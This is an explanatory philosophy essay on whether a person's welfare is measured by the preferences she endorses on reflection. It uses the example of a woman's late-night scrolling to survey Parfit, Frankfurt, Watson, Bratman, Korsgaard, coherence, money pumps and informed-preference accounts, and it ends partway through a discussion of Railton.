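# Self-endorsed preferences as the measure of a person's welfare

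## What it means to measure welfare by what a person endorses

Welfare, or well-being, is how well a life goes for the person who lives it. Many philosophers and economists, and some AI researchers, hold that a person's own preferences determine her welfare, particularly those she would endorse after thinking them over. The view is attractive because it makes each person the final judge of her own welfare. But it faces an immediate difficulty because people often have more than one attitude to what they want.

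Ruth scrolls through short videos in bed every night, often for an hour longer than she meant to. She wishes she didn't want to watch them and could leave her phone in the kitchen and sleep. But every so often, usually after a bad day at work, the videos make her laugh, and the next morning she is glad she watched them. So Ruth has a craving, a wish to be rid of it, and occasional approval afterwards. Which of these should a friend go by to judge what is good for her?

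Ruth's trouble is common. *Before You Scroll Again* (Ahmed, Enkmann and colleagues, 2026) followed 21 people, mostly undergraduates, for a week and asked them about regret after 1,445 social media sessions. The gap between the time people meant to spend and the time they felt they had spent predicted regret about twice as strongly as session length did. Regret was also higher at night. *What Social Media Use Do People Regret?* (Guo, Fu and colleagues, 2024) captured the screens of 17 Android users every five seconds for a week and had them mark the sessions they regretted. People most regretted picking up the phone with no purpose, and within social media apps they most regretted looking at comments and algorithmic recommendations.

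These samples are small, and they show what people regret, which may not be what is bad for them. Ahmed and colleagues treat regret as a direct measure of subjective harm. Using that measure in Ruth's case means assuming that her verdict afterwards counts for more than her craving at the time.

The philosopher Derek Parfit gave a reason not to rely only on a person's later verdict to decide what was better for them. In *What Makes Someone's Life Go Best* (Parfit, 1984), he imagines staying home to read *King Lear* instead of going to a party, and never regretting it. He would never have regretted going to the party either. If a lack of regret showed which evening was better, each evening would be better than the other. Parfit instead compares how glad he would have been in each case.

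### Welfare and evidence of welfare

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* defines well-being as what is ultimately good *for* a person, which separates it from moral and aesthetic value. A gift to charity may be morally good whether or not it is good for the giver. The word "ultimately" excludes things that are good or bad for a person only because of what they cause. Heathwood points out in *An Opinionated Guide to "What Makes Someone's Life Go Best"* that house fires make people worse off only by causing other things that are bad in themselves. Lost sleep is probably bad for Ruth in the same way, because of its effects on the following day. A welfare standard is the thing at the end of these chains of causes that determines how well her life goes.

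Preferences can be treated as evidence of a person's welfare or as what that welfare consists of, and economists have moved from the first view to the second. Heathwood (2014) traces this shift in *Desire-Fulfillment Theory*. A. C. Pigou, writing in 1920, took welfare to consist of states of consciousness and used people's desires, expressed in money, to measure them indirectly. Later welfare economists dropped the states of consciousness and treated getting what one prefers as welfare itself.

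Hausman and McPherson reject that step in *Preference Satisfaction and Welfare Economics* (2009). They argue that people's preferences are not always about their own interests, and that false beliefs can lead people to prefer what is worse for them. They would use preferences only as evidence of welfare. In *Can an evidential account justify relying on preferences for well-being policy?*, Hersch sets out the conditions Hausman places on such evidence: the person has true beliefs about her options, is a competent judge of what is good for her, and aims at her own good when she chooses. A smoker who knows that smoking is bad for her but smokes out of weakness of will fails the last condition, as Ruth seems to on most nights.

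Deciding when these conditions hold requires some idea of welfare. Hausman relies only on platitudes, such as that enjoyment is good for people and illness is bad. Hersch objects that the same platitudes would equally justify using life-satisfaction surveys as evidence, and would not show which to trust when surveys and choices disagree. Sarch (2015), in *Hausman and McPherson on Welfare Economics and Preference Satisfaction Theories of Welfare*, also argues that calling preferences fallible evidence does not fully solve the economists' problem. When the evidence conflicts, as in Ruth's case, someone has to say what it is evidence of.

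Philosophers usually sort welfare standards into three families. Hedonists hold that welfare is the balance of pleasure over pain. In Ruth's case, they would weigh the laughter against the boredom and the next day's tiredness, and her opinion of her habit would matter only to the extent that it made her feel better or worse.

On preference accounts, a person's life goes well to the extent that she gets what she prefers, whether or not she feels anything when she gets it. On this view, someone who wants to write a great novel gains nothing from a machine that gives her only the experience of having written one.

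Objective-list theorists hold that some things, such as knowledge and friendship, are good for people whether or not they want them. If sleep and time with friends belong on the list, or lead to things that do, the scrolling may be bad for Ruth however she feels about it.

### Kinds of preference

"What Ruth prefers" can mean several things. Her *chosen* preference is what her behavior shows, and by that measure she prefers videos to sleep. Her *stated* preference is what she tells a friend or a survey, and it may well be the reverse. Her wish not to want the videos is a *higher-order* preference, which is a preference about her own preferences. The philosopher Harry Frankfurt built his hierarchy of desires on preferences of this kind.

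An *informed* preference is one a person would hold if she knew more. Fumagalli (2025), in *A Defence of Informed Preference Satisfaction Theories of Welfare*, distinguishes two kinds. What he calls informed preferences are those a person can form from accurate information and considered judgement. Ideal preferences are those she would have with complete information and unlimited cognitive ability. Both must be consistent to some extent, for instance in that someone who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C, but for informed preferences this requirement is a matter of degree. Fumagalli defends theories of welfare based on informed preferences and thinks those based on ideal preferences are untenable.

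An *endorsed* preference is one Ruth stands behind after considering where it came from and what it does to her. Being informed does not guarantee endorsement, because she could know everything about sleep and recommendation algorithms and never ask herself whether she wants to keep wanting the videos. People also firmly endorse preferences that rest on mistakes, so a preference can be endorsed without being informed.

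What a person wants can differ from what she endorses, partly because philosophers disagree about what wanting is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desire* (2009) sets out the main theories. On the most widely held one, to want something is to be disposed to do whatever one believes will bring it about. Others tie wanting to taking pleasure in the thing, or to the thing's appearing good. On a dull night, Ruth may want the videos only in the sense that she keeps scrolling. Heathwood suggests that preference accounts might count only what a person finds truly appealing, and leave out what she is merely disposed to pursue.

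### From actual to endorsed preferences

The simplest preference account says that a person is better off to the extent that she gets what she wants now. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy tests this account with the case of an angry adolescent whose mother has forbidden him to go to a nightclub. He holds a gun to his own head, wanting to pull the trigger to get back at her. That may be what he wants most at that moment, but it clearly would not be best for him. The account gets this case wrong because it counts only present preferences. Counting the preferences of a whole life fixes the problem, because nearly everything the boy would want later if he lived weighs against what he wants tonight.

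Counting over a lifetime means giving each satisfied desire a positive number and each frustrated one a negative number, with larger numbers for stronger desires, and adding them up. The best life has the highest total. Parfit calls theories of this sort "summative" and objects to them by imagining that someone offers to improve your life by injecting you with a drug. From then on, you will wake each morning with an extremely strong desire for another dose. The dose is neither pleasant nor painful, but going without it for more than an hour is very painful, and you will never run out.

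If satisfying a daily craving counts for 10 and your standing wish not to be an addict counts for minus 2 a day, a year of addiction adds 2,920 to your total. The exact numbers do not matter as long as the craving is stronger than the wish, which Parfit thinks is likely. The summative theorist therefore has to say that the injection makes you better off. Parfit finds this implausible, and most people would probably turn the offer down. Ruth's evenings can have the same structure, when she satisfies dozens of small wants while her single wish to be asleep goes unsatisfied.

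An obvious repair is to ignore any desire the person would prefer not to have. That would exclude the craving for the drug, and probably Ruth's craving too. Parfit rejects this repair because it gives the wrong result about pain. Someone in agony intensely desires not to be in that state, and would also prefer not to have that desire, because the state would not be painful if she did not mind it. If unwanted desires do not count, her agony is not bad for her, which is absurd. Heathwood adds that people who never examine their desires would not benefit from satisfying them, and neither would animals that cannot form preferences about their preferences.

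Parfit prefers to count only *global* preferences, those about one's life as a whole or about a part of it considered as a whole. Suppose a person would rather not live as an addict. She has already taken her morning cravings into account in forming that preference, so they are not counted again. This is a large step toward endorsement, because it gives authority to the person's own judgement about her wants.

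Heathwood questions the drug case itself, doubting that anyone could strongly want the injection, know she was getting it, still want it as she got it, and feel no pleasure at all. Parfit himself counts an experience as pleasant if the person wants it while having it. If the dose is pleasant and harmless, being hooked on it looks much like looking forward to coffee every morning, and the case seems troubling mostly because of the word "addiction". This objection seems right about the case as Parfit describes it, but it helps less with Ruth, whose habit makes her lose sleep and who often does not enjoy it.

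Global preferences can also be a poor measure of welfare when a person lacks knowledge, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates with the example of an orphan monk. He began his training at the earliest possible age and has lived a very sheltered life. He can stay a monk, or leave the monastery to work as a cook or a gardener. He chooses to stay because he has no conception of the other two lives. His preference concerns his whole life, and nothing suggests that he wishes he didn't have it, yet he might be better off as a gardener. The informed-preference account addresses this problem by defining the best life for him as the one he would want if he knew all the relevant facts, except facts about what is valuable.

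A summative theorist can explain the monk's case differently. Heathwood describes someone who has no wish to try an unfamiliar cuisine but would love it once he did. Trying it is better for him because he would then have strong desires and satisfy them, and this explanation doesn't depend on what a better-informed version of him would prefer. The same could be true of the monk in the garden. His case therefore shows that his present preference is a poor guide to his welfare, but not that informed preferences must replace it. The informed-preference account does leave the judgement to the monk himself, once he knows what a gardener's life is like.

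That judge is partly imaginary, so what the judge wants may not be good for the actual person. Heathwood reports an example from James Griffin, who has no taste for caviar but might want it if he fully appreciated it. Giving caviar to the actual Griffin would not benefit him. The standard reply is to ask what the informed Griffin would want *for* the actual one, which is presumably not caviar. With this change, the standard comes close to reflective endorsement, meaning what a person would want for herself, taking her life as a whole, with adequate information and after considering her own desires.

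### Three claims about endorsement

Someone who says that Ruth "really" wants to sleep may be making any of three claims, and people often present an argument for one as if it supported another.

People who measure welfare by endorsement may mean that endorsing a value makes it a person's own. On this claim, Ruth's wish to sleep is her own, while the craving is something that happens to her. The claim leaves open whether a value is good for the person who holds it. A woman may tell the truth because honesty matters to her and be much worse off for it, though the value is still her own.

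They may mean that endorsement determines what is *good for* Ruth. This is the claim about welfare, and the one that the cases of the adolescent, the drug and the monk bear on. Someone can accept it without thinking that every preference that determines what is good for Ruth already feels like her own. If Ruth were fully informed, she might have preferences about her present life that she would not now recognize as hers.

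Or they may mean that *other people should act* on what she endorses. No theory of welfare implies this by itself. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that a person could hold a highly elitist view of what is good for people and still oppose all paternalism. Suppose Ruth installs an app at noon that locks her phone at eleven, and at half past eleven, after a miserable day, she asks it to let her in. Even if an hour of videos would be good for her tonight, that doesn't settle what the app's maker should do. It might be obliged to keep the phone locked, because she asked for that with a clear head, or to unlock it, because the phone and the evening are hers.

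Four positions differ on how far endorsement can support these claims. Defenders of reflective endorsement measure Ruth's good by what she would endorse on reflection. Defenders of coherence also want her preferences to fit together. Skeptics about the unified self reply that she has competing motives and no single underlying set of preferences, a worry related to what Fumagalli calls the objection from "inner rational agents". Critics of endorsement say that even if Ruth had a unified self, she could be wrong about her own welfare, for instance if she had learned from hardship to want very little. The positions disagree about whether Ruth has a single self that can endorse preferences, whether she would reach the same conclusions however her reflection began, and whether something she knowingly approves of can still be bad for her.

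## The case for reflective endorsement

The case for reflective endorsement starts from the claim that Ruth's wish to sleep is her own in a way that her craving is not, although both occur in her mind. Bodily movements show a similar distinction. When a doctor's hammer makes a patient's knee jerk, the knee is the patient's, but the movement is not something the patient did. Harry Frankfurt, in a passage that the philosopher Scanlon quotes, argues that the same is true of minds. A person is passive toward some of the passions that occur in him, and the fact that they occur in nobody else does not make them his in the sense that matters.

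### Frankfurt's hierarchy of desires

In *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person*, Frankfurt (1971) explains the difference by sorting desires into levels. A first-order desire is a desire to do something, such as watch another video. Ruth's wish not to want the videos is a second-order desire, because it is about a first-order one. He uses "will" for the first-order desire that moves a person to act. Someone who wants a particular desire to be her will has what he calls a second-order volition.

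A second-order desire is a volition only if the person wants the first-order desire to determine what they do. Frankfurt imagines a doctor who treats drug addicts and wants to feel their craving so that he can understand them better. He doesn't want to act on the craving, and may even arrange things so that he can't get the drug, so his second-order desire isn't a volition. Ruth at midnight wants to watch and wants to sleep, and she has a volition because she wants the desire for sleep to determine what she does.

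Frankfurt then compares three addicts with the same irresistible craving. The unwilling addict hates his addiction, fights it and always loses. He wants both to take the drug and to refrain, but he wants the desire to refrain to be the one that moves him. By forming this volition, he makes the desire to refrain more truly his own and withdraws from the desire for the drug. He can then say that a force other than himself made him take the drug, which would otherwise be a puzzling claim about his own desire.

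The wanton addict may have the same two desires but has no volition about them. Frankfurt calls a creature a wanton if it doesn't care which of its desires moves it, and he counts all animals and very young children as wantons. The wanton addict may plan carefully how to get his drug, but he can neither win nor lose the struggle between his desires, since he hasn't taken a side. The willing addict is delighted with his addiction and would try to restore the craving if it faded. He would take the drug whether or not he wanted to be an addict, so his will isn't free, but it is his own because it is the will he wants.

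On this account, whether a desire is a person's own depends on whether she endorses it, not on where it came from or whether she could resist it. This doesn't require constant self-scrutiny. Some people who want to be kind are kind without thinking about it, while others have to struggle. Frankfurt also sets almost no limits on a person's grounds for endorsing a desire, and allows that she may form her volitions capriciously, with no serious thought about what is at stake.

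### Watson's objection

In *Free Agency*, Watson (1975) asks what gives a second-order volition its special connection to the person. It is itself a desire, so when two first-order desires conflict, it is one more competing desire, and nothing yet explains why it should prevail. A person could be a wanton about her second-order desires, having several and not caring which prevails. Ruth might want to be free of her craving and also want to be an easygoing person who enjoys silly videos without guilt. If a third-order desire settled which of these was really hers, the same question would arise about that desire, and so on without end.

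Frankfurt anticipated the regress. He thought that a decisive commitment to a first-order desire "resounds" through all the higher levels and leaves nothing further to ask. Someone who wants, without reservation, to act on his desire to concentrate on his work can properly refuse to discuss whether he wants to want that. Watson finds this arbitrary, because refusing to go on to a higher level doesn't explain why the level where one stopped has any authority.

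Philosophers call this the authority problem, and it arises for any mental state proposed as the person's own voice, whether a desire, a decision or a plan. She could presumably have that state and feel estranged from it. If it counts as her voice only when she endorses it, then her endorsement needs endorsing too. If it counts even when she is estranged from it, then her estrangement from the craving was no reason to exclude the craving.

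Chen (2024), in *Frankfurt's concept of identification*, lists another possibility, that something outside the hierarchy gives the higher desires their authority. The hierarchy alone would then not fully explain what makes a desire a person's own. Frankfurt accepted that his first version was incomplete in this way, and he and others have proposed several ways to complete or replace it.

### Decision, wholeheartedness and satisfaction

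Frankfurt's first revision, in *Identification and Wholeheartedness* (1987), rests on an analogy with arithmetic, which Peeters sets out in *Frankfurt on Identification and Satisfaction* (2016). Someone who adds up a column of figures could go on checking the sum forever, but it isn't arbitrary to stop once her results agree and she has no reason to expect a different one. In the same way, a person who finds no conflict in her attitude to a desire can decide in its favor and stop there, and the decision makes the desire fully hers. Frankfurt calls this unreserved commitment wholeheartedness.

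One of his examples is a man who wants to compliment an acquaintance on a recent success but also notices a jealous wish to injure him. Once the man sides with the desire to compliment, the jealousy may persist, but the struggle changes from one between two of his desires to one between him and his jealousy.

The analogy with checking a sum is weaker than it looks, because a sum has a correct answer and agreement between the checks is evidence that one has found it. Frankfurt does not require volitions to have a correct answer. Chen describes someone who reflects, feels no conflict and, when a friend asks why he decided as he did, answers that he just feels like it. He is wholehearted, but his decision is about as arbitrary as a die roll. His lack of doubt explains why he stopped reflecting, but it does not explain why his decision has authority.

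Wholeheartedness also has a drawback for people with mixed feelings. A person who wants both to see a film and to play football can do one today and the other tomorrow. Freud's patient known as the Rat Man, who both loved and hated his father, could not resolve his conflict that way. Frankfurt thought someone like him should side decisively with one of the two attitudes. David Velleman replied that the Rat Man had made himself ill in roughly this way, by acknowledging only his love and cutting his hatred off from it. Frankfurt answered that, unlike repression, identifying with one attitude does not hide the other from the person who has it.

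That seems to answer the charge of repression, but not Peeters's simpler complaint that the jealous man's jealousy is still his, whatever he thinks of it. Jech (2009), in *Wholehearted Love*, also argues that on Frankfurt's assumptions, disowning a desire is little more than self-deception. Feldman and Hazlett, in *In Defense of Ambivalence*, deny that wholeheartedness is an ideal, because ambivalence sometimes makes a person better off.

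In *The Faintest Passion* (1992), Frankfurt put less weight on the act of deciding. He now held that a person identifies with a desire when she has a higher-order desire in its favor and is satisfied with that higher-order desire. Being satisfied means only that she has no tendency to change her condition. This requires no further attitude, so the regress stops. But people can lack any tendency to change because they are exhausted or depressed. If a pushy friend had talked Ruth into wanting to be more ambitious, and she was too worn out to question it, her resignation wouldn't make the wish her own.

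Satisfaction also makes the hierarchy look unnecessary. If a second-order desire can represent Ruth's own view just because she is satisfied with it, a first-order desire presumably can too. Frankfurt later came close to accepting this when he described identifying with the contents of one's own mind as the default. Yet Frankfurt (2005) also held that people who take themselves seriously don't accept themselves "just as we come" and want to get things right. If there is something to get right, satisfaction isn't enough, because a person could be satisfied with a desire and still be mistaken.

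*The Passivity of Self-Satisfaction* argues, in partial defense, that critics who complain about missing normative foundations often overlook what Frankfurt was trying to explain, which is how people avoid being passive about what they care about. His last answer relied on cares that a person cannot give up at will. Enríquez, in *Harry Frankfurt on Identification and Identity*, traces his move from decisions, which people largely control, to loves that they control much less. A parent's love for a child is very hard to give up, but an addiction is hard to give up too. Frankfurt can distinguish them by pointing out that the parent doesn't want to be rid of the love, though this brings back the question of why that attitude has authority.

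### What a person values

Watson's own answer drops the hierarchy and distinguishes wanting from valuing. A squash player who is losing badly may want to smash his opponent in the face with the racket. He sees nothing good in the injury, not even a small good that other considerations outweigh. Watson holds that such desires have a different source from values, since they arise and persist regardless of what the person judges to be good. A person's values are the principles and ends that she would say, when calm and not deceiving herself, define a good, fulfilling and defensible life.

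On this account, Ruth asks what is worth doing tonight. She doesn't need to start by surveying her desires and choosing a favorite. If she concludes that sleep is worth doing, she will also want her desire for sleep to prevail, but this second-order desire follows from her judgment and gets its authority from that judgment.

Valuing doesn't always oppose appetite, either. People value eating partly because they enjoy it when they are hungry, and most would be uneasy about living on tasteless capsules. Ruth could likewise judge that an hour of silly videos is worth having only after a terrible day. That judgment would fit both her regret on most nights and her approval on some mornings, whereas a simple wish to be rid of the craving would not.

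Watson stops the regress by pointing out that a person can challenge any of her values but can't disown all of them at once. To disown one, she has to judge, from the point of view of her other values, that it isn't worth holding. For example, someone brought up to think that divorce is always wrong may come to see no justification for staying in her marriage. If her aversion to divorce lingers, it is a product of her upbringing and not one of her values.

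This answer also has problems. Watson admits that crediting most people with an articulate conception of the good is something of a fiction. He also notes that a strong desire can temporarily change what a person judges to be good, so at midnight Ruth may sincerely think another half hour is worthwhile. Going by her calmer judgment seems sensible, but defenders of this answer must explain why calm moments have more authority, and on a miserable evening she may notice something about her life that she overlooks at noon.

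Watson conceded in *Free Action and Free Will* (1987) that people can also embrace what they don't judge best, as when someone throws herself into an activity because it is fun or thrilling and doesn't feel estranged from it. A person may also have more than one set of values to judge from. Watson was inclined to think in the 1975 paper that if such a split is severe enough, having more than one standpoint amounts to having none.

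### Policies and practical identities

The philosopher Michael Bratman argues that some attitudes have authority because of how they organize a person's life over time. One such attitude is what he calls a self-governing policy, a general intention about how to treat one's own desires when deciding what to do. A writer's policy might be to give great weight to honesty, an irritable man's to give no weight to his impatience, and Ruth's to ignore the urge to check her phone after eleven. Sayre-McCord and Smith, in *Desires…and Beliefs…of One's Own*, consider this the most plausible version of the hierarchical account.

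A policy connects what Ruth does tonight with what she decided last month and what she intends for next year. John Locke and his successors thought that psychological connections of roughly this kind make someone the same person over time. Bratman therefore thinks that a policy can represent her without the support of a higher policy, as long as her other policies don't conflict with it.

He prefers policies to Watson's value judgments partly because such judgments often leave important choices open. A woman may think that a life centered on music and a life centered on her family would both be good, and still have to decide how much weight to give each. The policy she adopts is hers even though she doesn't think the alternative is worse.

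But a person can outgrow a policy. Suppose a man has for years had a policy of giving way to his older brother, and now sees that his brother exploits him for it. The policy still organizes his life and connects his past with his present, yet he may resent it as much as he might resent a craving.

Sayre-McCord and Smith have another worry. If someone can have a policy of treating a desire as a reason while believing that it is no reason at all, then she is only acting as if it were one, and it is hard to see why that would make the desire hers. If nobody can have such a policy while believing this, then having one probably already involves the kind of judgment Watson had in mind.

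Christine Korsgaard, a Kantian, looks for the stopping point in reflection. In *The Sources of Normativity* (1996), she argues that a being aware of its own impulses can always ask whether to act on them, and that the strength of an impulse doesn't settle whether to act on it, so the being needs a reason. It finds reasons in its practical identity, a description under which it values itself and finds its life worth living. If Ruth values herself as a reliable friend, she has a reason to get enough sleep to meet a friend for breakfast.

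Ruth can question any of her identities and give some of them up, but Korsgaard claims that she can't give up all of them and still have reasons to do anything. Anyone who acts for reasons therefore already values herself as a being who needs some practical identity, and this ends the regress. Watson shows only that nobody can reject everything at once, whereas Korsgaard claims the stronger result that there is one particular thing nobody who acts for reasons can reject.

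The drawback is that Korsgaard's stopping point has little content. Valuing herself as a reflective being doesn't tell Ruth whether to be a disciplined sleeper or an easygoing late-night scroller. On most nights Ruth also seems to act without endorsing what she does, so Korsgaard has to treat those nights as defective cases of action. David Enoch's deeper objection, in *Agency, Shmagency* (2006), is that a person could grant everything Korsgaard says about agency and still ask why she should care about being an agent, which brings back the authority problem.

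### Which reply does best

Watson's reply is the best answer to the authority problem, largely because it doesn't require a mental state that nobody could disown. If Ruth comes to doubt her judgment about sleep, she doesn't need a higher judgment to confirm it. She can reconsider sleep itself, how she feels the next day, and what she would be giving up. For her, "Do I really stand behind this?" is much the same question as "Is it really worth it?", and she answers the second by thinking about sleep rather than herself.

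This also suggests a better explanation, that the craving feels alien because it stays the same whatever she concludes. The philosopher Richard Moran has developed a similar account, in which a person identifies with an attitude when it responds to her own view of the reasons for it. The account can accommodate Bratman's policies when her reasons don't settle the matter. It doesn't guarantee that her judgments will be consistent with one another, which is why some philosophers base autonomy on coherence.

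Even so, Frankfurt's hierarchy explains only one sense in which an attitude can be someone's own. Sayre-McCord and Smith describe an alcoholic who sincerely wants not to act on her desire to drink, although the desire is so central to who she is that she couldn't honestly disown it. They identify a person with the attitudes that remain stable through experience, new information and reflection, whether or not she approves of them. A mother's belief that her son is a responsible supermarket employee is her own in this sense if she would keep it whatever the evidence. They accept that Frankfurt's hierarchy may capture what a person *willingly* owns. An argument from ownership to welfare needs willing ownership, because the fact that the desire to drink is central to who the alcoholic is gives us no reason to think that drinking is good for her.

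### From ownership to welfare

Frankfurt connected ownership to welfare only modestly. Someone who has the will she wants finds some satisfaction in it, and someone who doesn't is frustrated, because she finds herself a helpless bystander to the forces that move her. Being estranged from her own will is therefore bad for her. But his subject was freedom, and he noted that a person may have all the freedom she could want and still lack other good things.

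A more ambitious argument draws on Peter Railton's *Facts and Values* (1986). Railton held that whatever is intrinsically good for a person must be something she would find at least somewhat compelling or attractive if she were rational and aware. Philosophers call this the resonance constraint. Suppose someone tells Ruth that her life would go best if she devoted it to collecting stamps, even if she learned everything about stamps, thought about them clearly and still found nothing in them to care about. It is hard to see how collecting stamps could be good *for her*. The condition about being rational and aware matters because many things could be good for a severely depressed person even if she finds nothing attractive.

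A defender of endorsement can argue that what is good for Ruth must not be alien to her, so it has to connect with some attitude of hers. An attitude she regards as not her own can't provide the connection, because satisfying it would give her nothing that she herself wanted. The attitudes that are most fully her own are the ones she endorses on reflection. Her life therefore goes well to the extent that she satisfies the attitudes she endorses. This would explain why satisfying the craving in Parfit's drug example adds nothing to the addict's life, however often it happens.

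Railton's constraint supports only the beginning of this argument. It excludes goods that could never appeal to a person, but it doesn't imply that everything she endorses is good for her. It also doesn't single out endorsement from her other attitudes, since an unwilling addict can find a drug compelling, and a baby can find warmth and milk attractive, without endorsing them. Railton himself used a form of the informed-preference account, in which Ruth's good depends on what a fully informed Ruth would want the actual Ruth to want. The informed Ruth might well approve of the process that produced her, but that wouldn't make her advice the actual Ruth's own.

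The argument therefore depends mostly on the claim that an attitude a person disowns can't contribute to her welfare. This seems true of the craving in Parfit's example but false of pain, as his case of agony shows. Endorsement may determine how much a career or a friendship contributes to someone's life, but not whether a toothache is bad for her.

Watson's definition of values raises another problem, because it includes what a person considers defensible as well as what she considers fulfilling. The woman whose honesty leaves her much worse off may be living by values she considers defensible. Someone who measures welfare by endorsement must either count only values about how a person wants her own life to go or explain how telling the truth makes this woman better off despite the harm it does her.

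With these limits, the argument supports only the conclusion that, for people who reflect on their lives, succeeding at what they judge worthwhile is a large part of what makes those lives go well, and that Ruth's considered wish to sleep is a better guide to her good than her craving. The willing addict is a harder case. His addiction is his own by Frankfurt's standard, and by Watson's too if he judges the drug worth having, so anyone who measures his welfare by his endorsement alone has to accept that the drug makes his life go better.

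## The case for coherence

A person can endorse two values that she can't live by at the same time. Noggle (1999), in *Integrity, the Self, and Desire-Based Accounts of the Good*, discusses the philosopher Connie Rosati's example of a man whom Noggle calls Randy. Randy has memorized Ayn Rand's *The Virtue of Selfishness* and organized his life around its principles. He is also lonely and would very much like to have friends, but other people, including his own family, find him rude and dogmatic, which puzzles him. If Randy judges both his principles and friendship to be worth having, both are his values under Watson's definition, and a friend who wanted to help him would still not know which one to help him with.

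Defenders of coherence look at how each attitude fits with everything else the person wants, values and feels. Most adults have acquired many attitudes at different times, and some conflict. The coherence requirement is meant to select the attitudes that count as a person's values without relying on anyone else's opinion of what is good for her. Frankfurt and Watson already accepted part of this idea. They disagreed about which conflicts matter, but as *Autonomy and Personal Integration* (2005) points out, both thought that an action is less autonomous when it comes from an attitude that conflicts with certain others the person holds.

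### Thin and thick coherence

Economists and decision theorists usually call a person's preferences coherent if they are complete and transitive. They are complete if, for any two options, she either prefers one or is indifferent between them. Transitivity rules out cycles, such as preferring A to B, B to C, and C to A. Neither condition limits what she may prefer. Someone who ranked every option from most to least painful for herself could still have coherent preferences.

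If a person ranks a finite list of options in this way, we can give each option a number, called its utility, so that she always prefers the option with the higher number. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern extended this result to gambles in 1944. If her preferences among gambles meet some further conditions, she acts as if she were multiplying the utility of each outcome by its probability and choosing the gamble with the highest total. No such numbers exist for someone whose preferences form a cycle, because A's utility would have to be higher than itself.

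The thick sense concerns what a person's values are and how they support one another. *Value Coherence* (2001) contrasts this idea with theories on which a few values justify all the others, as when a utilitarian says art is valuable because it makes people happy. On a coherence theory, values can support one another without any one being the foundation. A woman may value cooking partly because she cooks for her friends, and value her friends partly for the meals they share. Some philosophers also require a person's values to fit her emotions and basic drives.

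A person can be coherent in one sense but not in another. Raibley (2013), in *Values, Agency, and Welfare*, discusses Daniel Haybron's example of Claudia, an attorney who prefers wealth and status to happiness. She has both, and her work leaves her anxious, short-tempered and mildly depressed. Nothing in the example suggests a cycle in her preferences, but her values fit her emotions badly. Another person might be unable to rank two careers that would each suit her values and temperament.

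### The money pump

The best-known argument for thin coherence is that a person without it can lose money for nothing. Suppose that Helen prefers living in New York to San Francisco, San Francisco to Los Angeles, and Los Angeles to New York. In each case, she would pay more than $10 to live in the city she prefers. She has a lease in Los Angeles, and a dealer offers to exchange it for a similar one in San Francisco for $10. He then offers her New York for another $10, and after that Los Angeles for another $10. She accepts each time, so she ends up with her original lease and $30 less, and the dealer can begin again. Philosophers call this a money pump.

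Helen can reason backward if she knows that the dealer will make only these three offers and will leave as soon as she refuses one. She would accept the last offer, so accepting the second would mean ending up in Los Angeles. She prefers San Francisco, so she refuses the second offer, having paid $10 for an exchange she wanted.

A more persistent dealer can still exploit her. Suppose he will visit three times whatever she does, and will always offer the city she prefers to the one she has. On the last visit she will accept. Knowing this, she will also accept on the second visit, because she prefers the city she will then end up with to the one she would end up with if she refused. If she refuses on the first visit, she will therefore end up in New York with $20 less. If she accepts, she will end up in Los Angeles with $30 less. She prefers Los Angeles to New York, so she accepts, and knowingly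 pays $30 to stay where she is.

Incomplete preferences are easier to defend. A woman might be unable to rank a job as a violinist against a job as a lawyer. She doesn't find them equally good, because an extra $1,000 a year for the lawyer's job wouldn't make her prefer it. She might exchange the violinist's job for the lawyer's, then exchange that for the same violinist's job at $1,000 a year less. She would have no preference against either exchange, but she would end up with a worse version of the job she started with.

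She can prevent this by never accepting an option that she considers worse than one she has already given up. This rule blocks the second exchange without forcing her to rank the two careers. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) similarly argue that rationality doesn't require preferences that a single utility function can represent, and that an agent can avoid exploitation without them. The rule does make her choices depend on her past, since she could have taken the lower-paid violinist's job if nobody had offered her the better-paid one.

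Helen could follow the rule too. She would pay once to move from Los Angeles to San Francisco, and then refuse to move to New York because she considers it worse than Los Angeles. But if she had started in San Francisco, she would move to New York and stay there. The rule protects her money, but it doesn't determine which city would be better for her.

Because Helen's preferences form a cycle, she prefers another city to whichever one she lives in, so her preferences do not make any city the best for her. For a theory of welfare, this is a more serious problem than the lost money. An incomplete ranking causes less trouble because it can still place many options below others.

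### Three ways to repair a cycle

Helen can remove the cycle by giving up any one of her three preferences.

| Preference she gives up | Her new ranking |
|---|---|
| Los Angeles over New York | New York, San Francisco, Los Angeles |
| New York over San Francisco | San Francisco, Los Angeles, New York |
| San Francisco over Los Angeles | Los Angeles, New York, San Francisco |

Each way of repairing the cycle puts a different city on top. Transitivity also requires her to reverse the preference she gives up. If she keeps New York over San Francisco and San Francisco over Los Angeles, she has to prefer New York to Los Angeles. Telling her to change as little as possible doesn't help her choose a repair, because each one keeps two of her three original preferences. Thin coherence rules out the cycle but does not show which of these rankings is really hers.

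More reflection might help if she looks at why her preferences form a cycle. Suppose she prefers New York to San Francisco for its theaters, San Francisco to Los Angeles because she has given up driving on principle, and Los Angeles to New York because dark winters make her miserable. She is using a different consideration to compare each pair. She could instead score every city out of ten on all three and add up the scores.

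| | Theater | Life without a car | Winters | Total | Total with theater doubled | Total with winters doubled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York | 10 | 9 | 1 | 20 | 30 | 21 |
| San Francisco | 7 | 8 | 6 | 21 | 28 | 27 |
| Los Angeles | 6 | 2 | 10 | 18 | 24 | 28 |

Helen's cycle disappears once she uses the same weights for every comparison, because each city then has a single total and the totals can be ranked. But where she should live now depends on the weights, so she needs some basis for choosing them. San Francisco comes first if the three considerations count equally, New York if theater counts double, and Los Angeles if winters do.

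The simplest basis for weighing a person's desires is their strength, but Parfit's drug example counts against this. Raibley similarly criticizes many desire theories for treating the satisfaction of a compulsion, such as compulsive hand-washing, as benefiting a person at least as much as success in what she cares about most.

### Better information

Richard Brandt and Peter Railton would start by correcting Helen's mistakes. In *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979), Brandt proposed a test he called cognitive psychotherapy, in which a person repeatedly and vividly brings the relevant facts to mind. He counted a desire as rational only if it would survive this process. If Helen's dread of New York winters came from one terrible week there as a child, it might fade once she thought properly about what most winters there are like.

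Railton measures a person's welfare by what she would want for her actual self if she were fully informed. In *Moral Realism* (1986), he gives the example of Lonnie, a traveler who feels ill and craves milk. Lonnie doesn't realize that he is dehydrated and that milk will make him feel worse. A fully informed Lonnie would want his actual self to drink clear fluids.

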